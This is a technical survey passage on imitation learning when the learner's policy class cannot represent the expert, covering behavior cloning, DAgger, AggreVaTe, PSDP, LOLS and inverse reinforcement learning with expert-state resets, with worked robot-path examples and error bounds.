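# Imitation Learning with Expert Resets and Local Search When the Expert Cannot Be Represented

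## Imitation when the learner cannot copy the expert

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task from demonstrations. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, even if it is another program or its performance is not the best possible. Demonstrations help most where people can do a task more easily than they can specify it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s, since good driving is easy to record but hard to define as a quantity to maximize.

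In practice, a learner often cannot copy the expert exactly, even though much of the theory assumes it could with enough data and computing time. A robot with weaker ankles than its teacher, for example, will make some errors however long it trains, so it is more useful to ask which errors would do little harm.

### A robot on a narrow path

A walking robot must take 100 steps to reach the end of a raised path about as wide as its feet. Before each step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, lean and joint speeds) and chooses an *action*, here a set of motor commands. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. The learner picks its policy from a *policy class* Π, the set of all policies it can represent and carry out. For instance, Π might contain the policies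 given by every setting of the weights in a particular neural network that drives a particular set of motors. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in an episode, here 100.

Each step also has a reward between 0 and 1. In the robot example, the robot gets 1 for every step that ends on the path and 0 for every step that ends off it, so an expert who never leaves the path receives a total of 100. The learner has the expert's states and actions, but it must do well under these rewards without observing them.

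The *value* V(s) of a state under a policy is the total reward the policy collects, on average, from that state to the end of the episode. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much more total reward the action leads to than the policy's average behavior. Suppose the robot has 40 steps left, a fall is final, and its current policy steps off the path half the time at this spot and never afterwards. The value of the state is then 20. Staying on the path has an action value of 40 and an advantage of +20, while stepping off has an action value of 0 and an advantage of −20.

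J(π) is the value of a policy π averaged over starting states. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call the difference J(expert) − J(π) the imitation gap, and the learner's job is to close it. Historically, the most common approach is *behavior cloning*, which collects pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, then fits the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the robot does not need to move while it trains.

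### Why some error never goes away

In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trace the imitation gap to three sources. Optimization error arises when training stops short of the best policy in the learner's class. Finite-data error arises because a limited set of demonstrations leaves part of the expert's behavior unknown. Approximation error, which they call misspecification error, arises when the class does not contain the expert's policy. It depends only on the expert and the class, so it remains even with unlimited data and computation. A problem is *realizable* if the class contains the expert's policy and *misspecified* otherwise.

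The most obvious reason a learner cannot copy an expert is that their bodies differ. A humanoid robot doesn't have a person's joints or proportions, so human motion doesn't map onto it exactly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a match isn't guaranteed even when an operator records the demonstrations by steering a robot of the same make and model, because manufacturing flaws and wear change the lengths of a robot's links and its other physical properties.

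Limited sensors can also keep a learner from copying the expert, though less visibly. If a human driver recognizes a hand gesture at an intersection but the car's perception system does not, two situations that call for different actions look identical to the learner. Robotics researchers create this problem on purpose when they train an expert in simulation with access to the exact state, then train a learner with only cameras to imitate it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study this practice in *To Distill or Decide?*. One camera image does not show velocity, so the usual remedy is to give the learner a short stack of recent observations, three in most of their experiments. On three simulated tasks (a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid), they still found persistent error in predicting the true state, especially early in the episode. They add that prediction error alone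 cannot show whether the information is missing or the network failed to extract it, which makes the sources of error hard to separate in practice.

Song and colleagues bound the effect of the missing information using the chance, at each step, that the best guess at the true state from everything observed so far is wrong. They prove that some policy using only the observations produces the same episodes as the expert, except with a probability of at most twice the sum of these chances over all steps. A chance of one in a thousand at each of 100 steps therefore allows a difference in up to a fifth of episodes. Randomness in the environment makes imitation less effective. As they added noise to the motors, imitating the expert that sees the full state performed worse relative to plain trial and error.

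*Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that experts often use richer representations than the learner's class allows. A small language model trained on a large one's text is in this position. The paper measures misspecification by the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in an episode. This standard is strict because a policy that errs independently at 1% of steps departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step episodes.

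### What a disagreement costs

The cost of a given amount of disagreement follows from an identity, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon. The version for a finite horizon, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves to students as an exercise, is

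J(expert) − J(π) = Σₕ Eₕ( Aₕ(s, a) ), for h = 1, …, H.

Here Eₕ is the average over the states and actions that the expert produces at step h, and Aₕ is the advantage under the *learner's* policy. So the gap is a sum over the expert's steps. Each term measures how much better the expert's action is than the learner's action would be on average, if the learner takes over afterwards.

To see why the lemma holds, suppose the expert takes the first k steps and then hands over to the learner. The expected total reward is the learner's when k = 0 and the expert's when k = H. Moving the handover from just before step h to just after it replaces only the learner's action at step h with the expert's, in a state the expert reached. This changes the expected total reward by the average advantage of the expert's action at that step. Summing the changes over all H moves gives the lemma.

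Now let ε be the rate of disagreement, meaning the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Where the two agree, the term in the sum is zero. Where they disagree it is at most H, because no more than H steps remain and none pays more than 1. The expected number of disagreements along the expert's route is εH, so

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ εH × H = εH².

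Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic bound for behavior cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which a single mistake can keep adding loss. Loss that grows faster than the horizon in this way is called *compounding error*. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound of the same order for experts who act on variables hidden from the learner, and recovers εH² when no variables are hidden.

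Suppose an episode lasts H = 100 steps and the learner fails to match the expert with probability ε = 0.01 at each step. It then makes one mistake per episode on average. If the robot loses one step's reward per mistake before returning to the path, it loses about one step's reward out of 100.

If the robot can never return to the path after a fall, it is still on the path after step t with probability 0.99 to the power t. Over 100 steps these probabilities add up to about 63, so the expected loss is about 37. The lemma gives the same loss as the sum of the expert's advantage at each step, which shrinks from 0.63 at the first step, when nearly the whole walk is still ahead, to 0.01 at the last.

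The worst-case bound is a loss of 100, which is the entire reward, and this bound is tight. The disagreement rate is an average over steps, so mistakes need not be spread evenly. A robot that always steps off the path at step 1, but would have copied the expert perfectly at each of the other 99 states, also has a disagreement rate of 0.01, and it collects no reward. Swamy and colleagues use an environment of this kind, which they call CLIFF, for several of their lower bounds.

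A mistake can also do some harm without being fatal. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen in which the predictor receives the correct previous output during training but its own previous output when deployed. At the same H and ε, the formula they quote gives about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions, whereas a test on correct inputs would have shown one.

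When the policy class contains the expert, the quadratic dependence on the horizon is less of a problem because more data pushes ε toward zero. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews results from 2024 in which behavior cloning in this setting depends on the horizon much more mildly than the classical analysis suggests. It also reviews results from 2025 in which the amplification returns when the class does not contain the expert.

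Under misspecification, ε has a positive lower bound, and the learner has to choose among imperfect policies. Behavior cloning picks the policy that disagrees with the expert least often on the demonstrations. Suppose the class has two policies and the expert's path has 100 states. The first policy leaves the path at step 1 and loses 100 in reward, though it would copy the expert everywhere else. The second disagrees with the expert at 5 of the states and loses one step's reward each time, for a total of 5. Their disagreement rates are 0.01 and 0.05, so behavior cloning selects the first policy. More demonstrations would only make this choice more likely.

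Querying the expert during training does not solve this problem by itself. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) describes a car near the edge of a cliff and a training method that treats all disagreements with the expert driver as equal. If the expert goes straight once the car is over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate there, so a policy trained this way may learn to drive off the cliff.

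### Mistakes the expert could undo

A learner that leaves the expert's path can stay off it until the end of the episode for two reasons. In CLIFF, there is no way back. In LOOP, which Swamy and colleagues pair with CLIFF, a way back exists, but the demonstrations never show it because the expert never strayed. A cloned policy that strays has no data on the states it reaches and may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The one-step recovery in the example above therefore assumed both that a way back existed and that the learner would take it.

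The lemma can also be applied in the opposite direction, by averaging over the states the *learner* visits and measuring how much its actions lose if the expert takes over from there. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can then lose. This is the problem's *recoverability*, and it gives a bound of uεH, where ε now measures disagreement with the expert on the learner's own states. If the expert could climb back onto the path in one step, u would be 1, and the bound with the earlier numbers would be 1 instead of 100. On CLIFF, u is about H, so the bound is no better than before.

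Their algorithm, DAgger, is a way to make this other ε small. It runs the learner, collects the expert's action for every state the learner reached, adds these examples to the dataset, retrains and repeats. The expert must therefore stay available during training. The policy class must also be able to reproduce the expert's actions, because the ε in DAgger's guarantee is the error of the best single policy in the class over all the states visited in training. If no policy in the class can match the expert on those states, that error stays above zero.

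Some roboticists shorten the horizon by having the policy make fewer decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes compounding error as a frequent argument for executing many actions per decision. With ten actions per decision, a 100-step task requires 10 decisions instead of 100, but the robot takes nine of every ten steps without using a new observation.

### Imitation as a game

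Behavior cloning compares actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) compares where the actions lead, and in the form that matters for imitation it is a two-player game. One player picks a policy π from the class Π. The other, the reward chooser, picks a reward function r from a class R of candidates and tries to find one under which the expert visibly outscores the learner:

min over π in Π, max over r in R, of J(expert, r) − J(π, r),

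where J(π, r) is the total that π collects when r does the scoring. If the true reward is somewhere in R, the gap under the true reward cannot exceed the gap under the worst one, so a policy that holds its own in the game also does well at the task. For driving, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest that R might include functions for keeping to the center of the lane and obeying the speed limit.

Algorithms play the game by alternately updating the reward and the policy. In each round, they run the current policy to collect episodes, then update the reward, in practice usually by training a classifier to tell the expert's episodes from the learner's. They then train the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. On the narrow path, the early rounds might produce a reward for not lying in the ditch. Once the learner stays upright, the remaining difference may be that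 it walks more slowly than the expert, and the next reward would favor speed. In many versions, the reward changes only a little each round and depends on all the policies so far.

Swamy and colleagues proved in 2021 that a policy within ε of equilibrium in this game has an imitation gap of order εH, whereas the corresponding guarantee for offline methods is of order εH². The improvement is real, but ε measures different things in the two bounds. Suppose a robot steps off at step 1 in a tenth of its episodes and otherwise copies the expert. Under behavior cloning, its disagreement rate is 0.001, because it matches the expert in the other 99 states, and 0.001 × 100² is 10. In the game, the same robot spends a tenth of all time steps in the ditch, which is a gap of 0.1 per step, and 0.1 × 100 is also 10. But the game's measure of error already includes the consequences of each mistake, so a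 learner that must make some mistakes has a reason to make the less harmful ones.

The policy step is the most demanding part of each round of the game, because the learner must solve a full reinforcement learning problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a tree in which every step offers |A| actions, each leading to a new branch, and the expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is nonzero at only one leaf. Until the learner reaches that leaf, every attempt scores zero and gives no hint about where to look next. Finding the leaf can take on the order of |A|ᴴ interactions with the environment, where H is the number of steps. With two actions and 100 steps, that is about 10³⁰ interactions for one round.

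The narrow path has the same structure. A beginner that falls within three steps never reaches step 60, so it cannot learn from a reward placed there. Swamy and colleagues call the arrangement counterintuitive because it solves the relatively easy problem of imitation by repeatedly solving a harder one. It is even odder because the demonstrations already contain the route.

### Starting an episode in the middle

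A simulator lets the learner avoid the search. Its state is a list of numbers, such as positions, joint angles and velocities, which a program can overwrite. To *reset* the robot to a chosen state is to load that state's numbers, such as those recorded at step 60 of a demonstration, and begin the episode there. The learner can then find out what works at step 60 without first discovering how to reach it. The *reset distribution* specifies which states training episodes start from and how often, and *local search* means improving the policy only at states drawn from that distribution.

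It is a strong assumption that the learner can be reset to the expert's states. Kakade and Langford considered access to a "restart distribution" much weaker than full knowledge of how the environment behaves, but much stronger than what they called irreversible experience, in which an agent follows a single trajectory and can never go back. Swamy and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced expert-state resets to IRL, note that most simulators permit resets but that it is unclear how to perform them in the physical world. Resets are unusually easy with text. In Sun and van der Schaar's account of language models, the state is the text so far and each action appends a token, so resetting means copying the opening of a document.

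Resets shorten the search, but they do not strengthen the robot's ankles. The robot may learn to walk on from step 60 when placed there and still be unable to reach step 60 by itself. How much of the factor H² can a learner remove when ε cannot reach zero? And what would that require in simulator runs, the ability to reset, access to the expert, or assumptions about how well its policy class can improve on its own mistakes?

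## 2002–2015: Local policy search from a given set of states

Local search from supplied states is about two decades older than the use of expert-state resets in IRL. The states should be those a good policy visits at each step, in roughly the same proportions, and they might come from prior knowledge, an older controller or an expert. The earliest methods assume that the learner can observe the reward, so an expert's only role is to supply states.

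### Working backwards from the last step

*Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) described PSDP, an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each step, starting with the last. It takes as input a reset distribution μₜ for each step t. At the last step, where only one action remains, it samples states from that step's distribution and picks the policy in Π whose action earns the highest average reward. It then moves back one step, samples states from that step's distribution, and judges each candidate policy by the reward for its action plus the reward the trained last-step policy earns afterwards. It continues this way back to step 1, then runs the H policies in order.

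Suppose a robot starts at a fork and takes three steps. One branch is a ledge, where each step earns a reward of 1, and the other is a gravel road, where each step earns 0.8. The ledge has a gap at the third step. The expert jumps it and earns 3 in total, but the learner's motors are too weak, so any action it takes at the gap earns 0. After one step on the ledge, a robot can also use its second step to climb down to the road, which earns 0.8. The reset states for the first two steps are the expert's (the fork, then the ledge), and those for the third are split evenly between the gap and the road.

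PSDP begins with step 3. At the gap, no action earns the learner any reward, while on the road it learns to keep walking, which earns 0.8. At step 2, staying on the ledge earns 1 now and 0 at the gap. Climbing down earns 0.8 now and 0.8 on the road, so the learner chooses that, for a total of 1.6. At the fork, the ledge therefore yields 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and the road at most 2.4, so the learner takes the ledge and leaves it after one step, which is the best it can physically do.

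Using only the expert's states gives a worse outcome. The expert is always at the gap at step 3, so the learner never practices on the road. If its untrained policy earns nothing on the road, climbing down at step 2 is worth only 0.8, while staying on the ledge is worth 1. So the learner stays, fails at the gap and collects 2.

An ordinary supervised learner can choose each step's policy. With two actions, PSDP draws states from μₜ, tries each action several times in each state, and follows the later steps' policies to the end of the episode. It labels the state with the better action and weights the example by the difference in reward, so mistakes that lose more reward count more in training. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with H and with the accuracy required, but does not depend on how many states the environment has.

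One test in the 2003 paper used a simulated robot with two legs and no knees, which moved by swinging along a bar. The reset states came from a simpler policy search that already kept the robot going, and PSDP cut its cost per step by 31%. Using a separate policy for each step also helped where sensors were poor. In a hallway maze whose middle cells all looked alike, no single deterministic policy reached the goal from every starting cell. PSDP found a schedule that did, which was to go right for long enough to clear the left half and then go left.

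### What the wrong states cost

Let ε be the most by which any step's policy falls short of the best one in the class, in total reward averaged over the reset states. Bagnell and colleagues average rewards over the episode. In totals, their guarantee is that for every sequence of policies π_ref drawn from the class,

J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ εH + dH².

Here d measures the mismatch between the supplied states and the ones π_ref visits. It is the absolute difference between each state's probability under the supplied distribution and under π_ref, summed over all states and averaged over the H steps. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap.

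The proof uses the same handover argument as the performance difference lemma. For each step t, it lets π_ref act up to that step and compares π_ref's action there with the learner's. In states drawn from μₜ, switching to π_ref's action gains at most ε, because the learner's policy for that step is within ε of the best in the class. The distribution of states that π_ref reaches may differ from μₜ. The switch changes the total by at most H in any state, so this difference adds at most H times the mismatch at that step. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

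With H = 100, a mismatch of only d = 0.01 gives a penalty of 100, which allows the learner to lose the entire reward. Bagnell and colleagues note that the dependence on d is tight in the worst case. If the policy class contains the expert, the expert can serve as π_ref, so d = 0 and the penalty vanishes. A misspecified learner must still take π_ref from the class, and the best policy there may visit different states from the expert. In the example, the expert's states differ completely from the best learner's at one step in three, so d = 2/3 and the penalty is 6, although the actual loss was 0.6.

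Distance is also a crude measure. If the reset data at step 3 are half gap and half road, d is still 1/3 and the penalty is still 3, yet the learner loses nothing because it has practiced everywhere it needed to. The coverage coefficient C fits this case better. It is the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the reset data. The best learner is always on the road at step 3, and half the reset states at that step are on the road, so C = 2.

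### One policy instead of H

Training one policy per step becomes impractical when episodes are long. Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* keeps a single policy instead. Each round searches for a second policy whose actions have a high average advantage over the current policy in the states that the current policy reaches from the reset distribution. If the advantage is large enough, the current policy becomes a mixture that follows the second policy with a small probability and otherwise acts as before. The small probability keeps the learner close to the states where it measured the advantage, since a full switch could lead it to states where the new policy is bad.

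Kakade and Langford discount future rewards, so H here is their effective horizon. The search for the second policy may fall short of the best possible average advantage by up to ε, measured in total reward. Every update improves performance from the reset distribution, and the algorithm stops after at most 72H²/ε² searches. The final policy then trails the optimal one by at most 2εCH². One factor of H counts the steps at which the optimal policy could gain, and the other arises because the restart states may make up only about one in H of the states the robot then visits.

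The ratio C replaces the distance d, so the reset states need only include the useful ones often enough. However, the result is a random mixture of policies, and Ross and colleagues object that some of these policies are worse than others, which can make a controller unstable. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that no version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation yet guarantees improvement at each step.

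*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gave another way to learn a single policy, called *no-regret policy iteration* (NRPI). NRPI repeatedly picks a random step t, starts the learner in a state from μₜ, tries an action, lets the current policy finish the episode and records the total. It keeps the data from all rounds. The training procedure must be a *no-regret* learner, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. In the limit, NRPI is at most dH² worse than any policy in the class, much like PSDP.

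Ross and Bagnell suggest using the expert's states for μₜ when there is an expert, and they recommend NRPI when no policy in the class is as good as the expert. This is already close to an expert reset. It doesn't require a simulator if the expert can operate the robot, since the expert can act for t − 1 steps and then hand over control. NRPI would find the best policy in the class if the reset states matched that policy's states, but Ross and Bagnell knew of no method guaranteed to produce such states.

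### Why good reset states are not enough

A bound that uses C in place of d needs an extra assumption about the policy class. By the handover argument, PSDP's loss is a sum, over steps, of how much better the target policy's action is than the learner's, averaged over the states the target visits. We can bound this by C times the same average over the reset states only if the difference is never negative. If the learner's action is worse in some states and better in others, the differences can cancel in the average over reset states but not in the average over the states the target visits.

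Comparing the learner with the *best possible* action in each state removes the negative terms. The learner must then come close to the best possible action, and a restricted class may not let it. *Policy completeness* is the assumption that it does. In the strict form, whatever policy the learner will follow later, the class contains a policy that picks the best current action in every state. A milder form averages over the reset distribution and measures the shortfall, called the policy completeness error:

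κ = Eμ( maxₐ Q(s, a) ) − max over π in Π of Eμ( Q(s, π(s)) ).

Eμ is the average over reset states, and Q is the action value under the learner's later policies, for a known reward. At step 3 of the example, jumping at the gap would have a value of 1, but policies in the class achieve only 0. The shortfall is therefore 1 at the gap and 0 on the road, which averages to κ = 0.5. If κ bounds the error at every step, PSDP loses at most CH(ε + κ), even against an expert outside the class, provided that C covers the expert's states.

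*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the modern guarantee for PSDP. If policy completeness holds and the coverage coefficient C is bounded, PSDP comes within any chosen distance of the optimum using a number of samples polynomial in C, H and the number of actions. This number depends on the size of the policy class only through its logarithm.

The assumption is hard to drop. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs environments with two actions and a coverage coefficient of only 6 where every deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs a number of samples exponential in H to come close to the best one. Even when the class contains an optimal policy, PSDP's worst case grows like C raised to a power proportional to H. A misspecified learner with well-chosen reset states can therefore still face an intractable problem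 if its class cannot express the improvements it finds.

### Labels for the learner's own states

An expert who remains available can do more than supply states, and DAgger has the expert label the learner's own. Its guarantee, in full, is

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ u·H·ε_class + a constant,

after a number of rounds of order uH, ignoring logarithms and assuming unlimited data in each round. Here u is the recoverability, and ε_class is the disagreement rate of the best single policy in the class over all the training states. Ross and colleagues point out that u does not grow with H if the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps.

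Recoverability describes the expert, so a strong expert can make recovery look easier than it is for the learner. Suppose the expert can always correct a bad lean in one step, so that u = 1. A robot with weak ankles may be unable to make the same correction. It would then disagree with the expert in every leaning state it reaches, which raises ε_class but not u.

The tests of DAgger used learners much simpler than their experts. In a kart-racing game, the expert was a person, and the learner steered using a linear function of the pixels in a shrunken screen image. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because nearly all of them showed the same good driving. DAgger's kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, about 15,000 labels. The general guarantee for finite data requires far more rounds, on the order of u²H², which is about a million laps for a 1,000-step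 lap and u = 1.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state, but the learner had only features of the screen and of recent actions. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before touching one, so it never showed how to get free. The player trained with DAgger learned to get free and traveled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

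### Counting what a mistake costs

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in the same 2014 paper as NRPI, weighs them by their consequences. The learner acts up to a random step and tries some action. The expert then finishes the episode, and AggreVaTe records the total reward from that action on. The next policy learns to choose actions with a high value under the expert. In the limit of many rounds and unlimited data,

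J(expert) − J(π) ≤ H·ε_class,

where ε_class now measures lost reward: the average gap between the best action's value and the learner's, with the expert taking over afterwards. The factor u has disappeared because the error already includes the cost of each mistake. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) compares the class with the expert's own action instead of the best one. The error can then be negative, so a learner can end up better than its teacher.

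AggreVaTe uses expert queries less efficiently than DAgger. A DAgger episode yields a label at each of its H states, whereas an AggreVaTe episode yields a single value estimate, for which the expert may have to act out the rest of the episode. AggreVaTe also requires measuring or estimating the reward. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

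AggreVaTe also scores each action as if the expert were about to take over, which is a weakness for misspecified learners. On the ledge at step 2, staying is worth 2 if the expert makes the jump, and climbing down is worth 1.6. AggreVaTe's learner therefore stays, reaches the gap without an expert, and collects 2 instead of 2.6. Ross and Bagnell describe the same failure with a driver who takes a narrow road between cliffs. If no policy in the class can stay on that road, the learner may still choose it over a longer, safe road it could manage.

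### Learning from a poor expert

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) addressed this weakness in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* with an algorithm called LOLS, for "locally optimal learning to search". They worked mainly on language tasks, in which a program builds a sentence's grammatical structure one decision at a time. They call the expert the reference policy, and it may be bad.

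LOLS runs the learner's policy up to each step and tries every available action there. It then finishes each trial with the expert with probability β and with the learner's current policy otherwise. With β = 1/2, staying on the ledge in the example is worth 1.5 on average, since it is worth 2 if the expert finishes and 1 if the learner does. If the learner can already walk the road, climbing down is worth 1.6 whichever policy finishes, so the learner climbs down. If it cannot yet walk the road, climbing down averages only 1.2, so it stays on the ledge.

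That second outcome fits what LOLS aims for, a policy that no change to a single decision can improve. Its guarantee combines this local optimality with the usual comparison to the expert:

β( J(reference) − J(π) ) + (1 − β) Σₜ Gₜ ≤ Hδ.

Gₜ, which is never negative, is the most the learner could gain by switching to another policy in the class at step t alone, and δ is the average training error. If the reference is good, the learner must nearly match it and be nearly locally optimal. If the reference is poor, the first term can be negative, which allows a large Gₜ, but only when the learner outperforms the reference. Even for an unrestricted class, δ may not be zero, because the action with the best average over the two ways of finishing may not be the best for either.

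Local optimality can also be slow to reach. Chang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time may need on the order of 2ᴴ updates to reach it, even when given the exact value of every policy it evaluates.

They tested the method on parsing newspaper sentences with each of three references. The first was optimal, the second was mediocre and guessed whenever the right move was not obvious, and the third was bad and chose arbitrary legal moves. In every case, the learner's own policy chose the states. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right parent.

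| Reference | Reference finishes | Mixture finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The left column is nearly AggreVaTe, and it is hurt most by a bad reference. Chang and colleagues also tried starting from the *reference's* states and letting the learner finish, as PSDP and NRPI do. With the optimal reference this scored 88.2, compared with 86.9 from the learner's own states, but it scored only 81.6 with the mediocre reference and 66.7 with the bad one. They attribute the risk to states that the learner will reach but the reference never does. In one of their counterexamples, the learner's features cannot distinguish two actions at the first step, so half the time it chooses the wrong one and enters a state absent from its training data. Starting from the expert's states therefore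 depends on a good expert and a learner that can stay near those states.

### Guarantees for an arbitrary policy class

DAgger's theory requires a no-regret learner, which can be computationally intractable for a general class of policies with discrete actions. Li and Zhang (2023) avoid this problem in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, where "agnostic" means that the class need not contain the expert. They assume that the learner can draw states from an exploratory distribution, similar to the reset distributions of PSDP. This distribution must have a bounded coverage coefficient C for every policy in the class, whereas PSDP has to cover only the target policy. They also assume a procedure that finds the policy with the fewest errors on any labeled dataset.

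Their algorithm, MFTPL-P, follows DAgger's loop but trains a group of policies in each round. Each member learns from all the expert's labels so far plus a random number of exploratory states labeled with random actions. This noise keeps the best fit from changing sharply between rounds. At each state, the group follows a member chosen at random.

The resulting loss is at most u·H·ε_class plus an estimation error. To make that error at most ε, the expert must label on the order of u²H²/ε² states, multiplied by √C and by terms for the numbers of actions and policies. Li and Zhang give H⁴/ε² for behavior cloning. With u = 1 and H = 100, u²H² is 10,000 and H⁴ is 100 million. The method saves the expert's time, but the number of training runs grows like u⁴H⁴/ε⁴.

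The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots, with 50 expert labels per round. In the misspecified versions, the learner was a linear policy or a network smaller than the expert's. MFTPL-P beat both DAgger and behavior cloning in most cases, and by wider margins when the policy class could not contain the expert. Its exploratory states came from earlier DAgger runs, which gave it an advantage, and states drawn uniformly at random worked less well. The guarantee also doesn't cover the continuous actions these robots used, because it assumes discrete ones.

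For practical use, Li and Zhang recommend Bootstrap-DAgger, a variant that needs no exploratory distribution. It trains a group of policies, each on a random resample of the expert's labels. With five policies, it took about twice as long to run as DAgger and outperformed it everywhere except on one robot in the realizable setting, where they tied. Li and Zhang then trained a single policy on the data the group had collected, and it did as well as the group. Training a group on DAgger's data brought no such gain. So the improvement came from the states that the group visited and had the expert label, and averaging the policies' actions added little.

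None of this guarantees that the learner finds the best policy in its class. Li and Zhang prove this with an example of a ski slope and a class of two policies. The first policy takes an easy route that the expert avoids, and has a total loss of 1. The second copies the expert's first turn onto a fast route, cannot make the next turn, and has a total loss of H − 1. The second agrees with the expert more often, so any no-regret learner settles on it, whether the learner counts disagreements as DAgger does or weighs them as AggreVaTe does. Li and Zhang suspect that, without further assumptions about the expert, finding the better policy may be as hard as reinforcement learning with an arbitrary policy class.

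## 2021–2023: Resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations

PSDP and NRPI measure improvement with a reward, which an imitator does not have. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues took the reward from the game between a policy and a reward chooser, and reset the learner to states from the expert's demonstrations. With these resets, the policy step in each round of IRL needs a number of interactions polynomial in the horizon, whereas ordinary IRL can need exponentially many. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), Swamy writes that, to the best of his knowledge, these are the first IRL algorithms with this property.

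### Matching averages

The analysis uses *moment matching*, an account of imitation that Swamy and colleagues published in 2021. A moment is the average total of some function of states and actions over an episode. For the robot on the narrow path, one function might be 1 on the path and 0 off it, and another might measure speed. Suppose the true reward is 0.7 times the first function plus 0.3 times the second. A learner that matches the expert's moments for both functions gets the same average reward as the expert, even if it doesn't know the weights. In general, the imitation gap is zero if the learner matches the expert's moments for every function in a class that contains the true reward.

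Imitation algorithms differ in which functions they match and on whose states they match them. In the table, ε is the learner's distance from equilibrium in the corresponding game, and u is recoverability.

| What the learner matches | Must the learner act? | Must the expert answer queries? | Worst-case gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rewards over whole episodes | Yes | No | εH | IRL |
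| Action values in the expert's states | No | No | εH² | Behavior cloning |
| Action values in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | εuH | DAgger |

These bounds hold for every algorithm of the given kind. The quadratic loss in the second row therefore comes from what the learner compares, and a better optimizer would not remove it.

The choice of functions also matters. In a simulated forest, an expert drone swerved around trees, sometimes left and sometimes right. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into a tree. DAgger's extra labels did not help, because DAgger still averaged left and right. A variant of DAgger called DAeQuIL got through the forest by matching functions that rewarded swerving in either direction.

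If the policy class contains the expert, some policy matches every moment, so the value of the game is zero. The 2021 analysis assumes this. Without the assumption, the value of the game is the gap that remains for the best realizable policy under the worst-case reward. In his thesis, Swamy bounds this gap with the help of an intermediate policy π*, which the learner does not need to be able to carry out. For any π* and any π in the class, the value of the game is at most

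max over r of ( J(expert, r) − J(π*, r) ) + E_π( Σₕ K(sₕ) · ‖π*(sₕ) − π(sₕ)‖ ).

The double bars measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state the learner visits. K(s) measures how much reward a wrong action in state s can lose if π* takes over afterwards. For the robot with weak ankles, π* might be a cautious walker that earns slightly less than the expert. If the robot can nearly copy that walker, and the walker could correct the robot's slips, then the game has a good solution even though the robot can never copy the expert, but IRL still has to find that solution.

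### The cost of searching for the reward

Matching rewards has the lowest bound in the table and does not need a live expert, but its search for a policy can be very long. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues proved that for some tasks, ordinary IRL needs on the order of |A|ᴴ interactions to find a policy whose gap to the expert is less than half the best possible total reward.

The proof uses the tree in which the expert always goes left and each candidate reward is positive at only one leaf. Some IRL algorithms optimize a new reward in each round, so every round can require a full search. Others optimize the average of all the rewards so far. Several leaves may have a positive average reward, but a leaf that the reward chooser has picked more than once has a higher one, so the learner still has to visit every leaf.

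Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular algorithm, improves the policy only slightly before the reward changes again. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that such an algorithm still has to solve the exploration problem at least once. In their runs, the reward chooser kept finding differences between learner and expert during the first 100,000 interactions.

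With H = 20 and |A| = 4, the tree has 4²⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. A learner placed at the expert's position on each level, with only the next action to choose, has 4 × 20 = 80 options in total. Swamy and colleagues used this comparison in 2021 to explain why matching action values is easier than matching rewards, and expert resets give IRL the same advantage.

### One policy per step: MMDP

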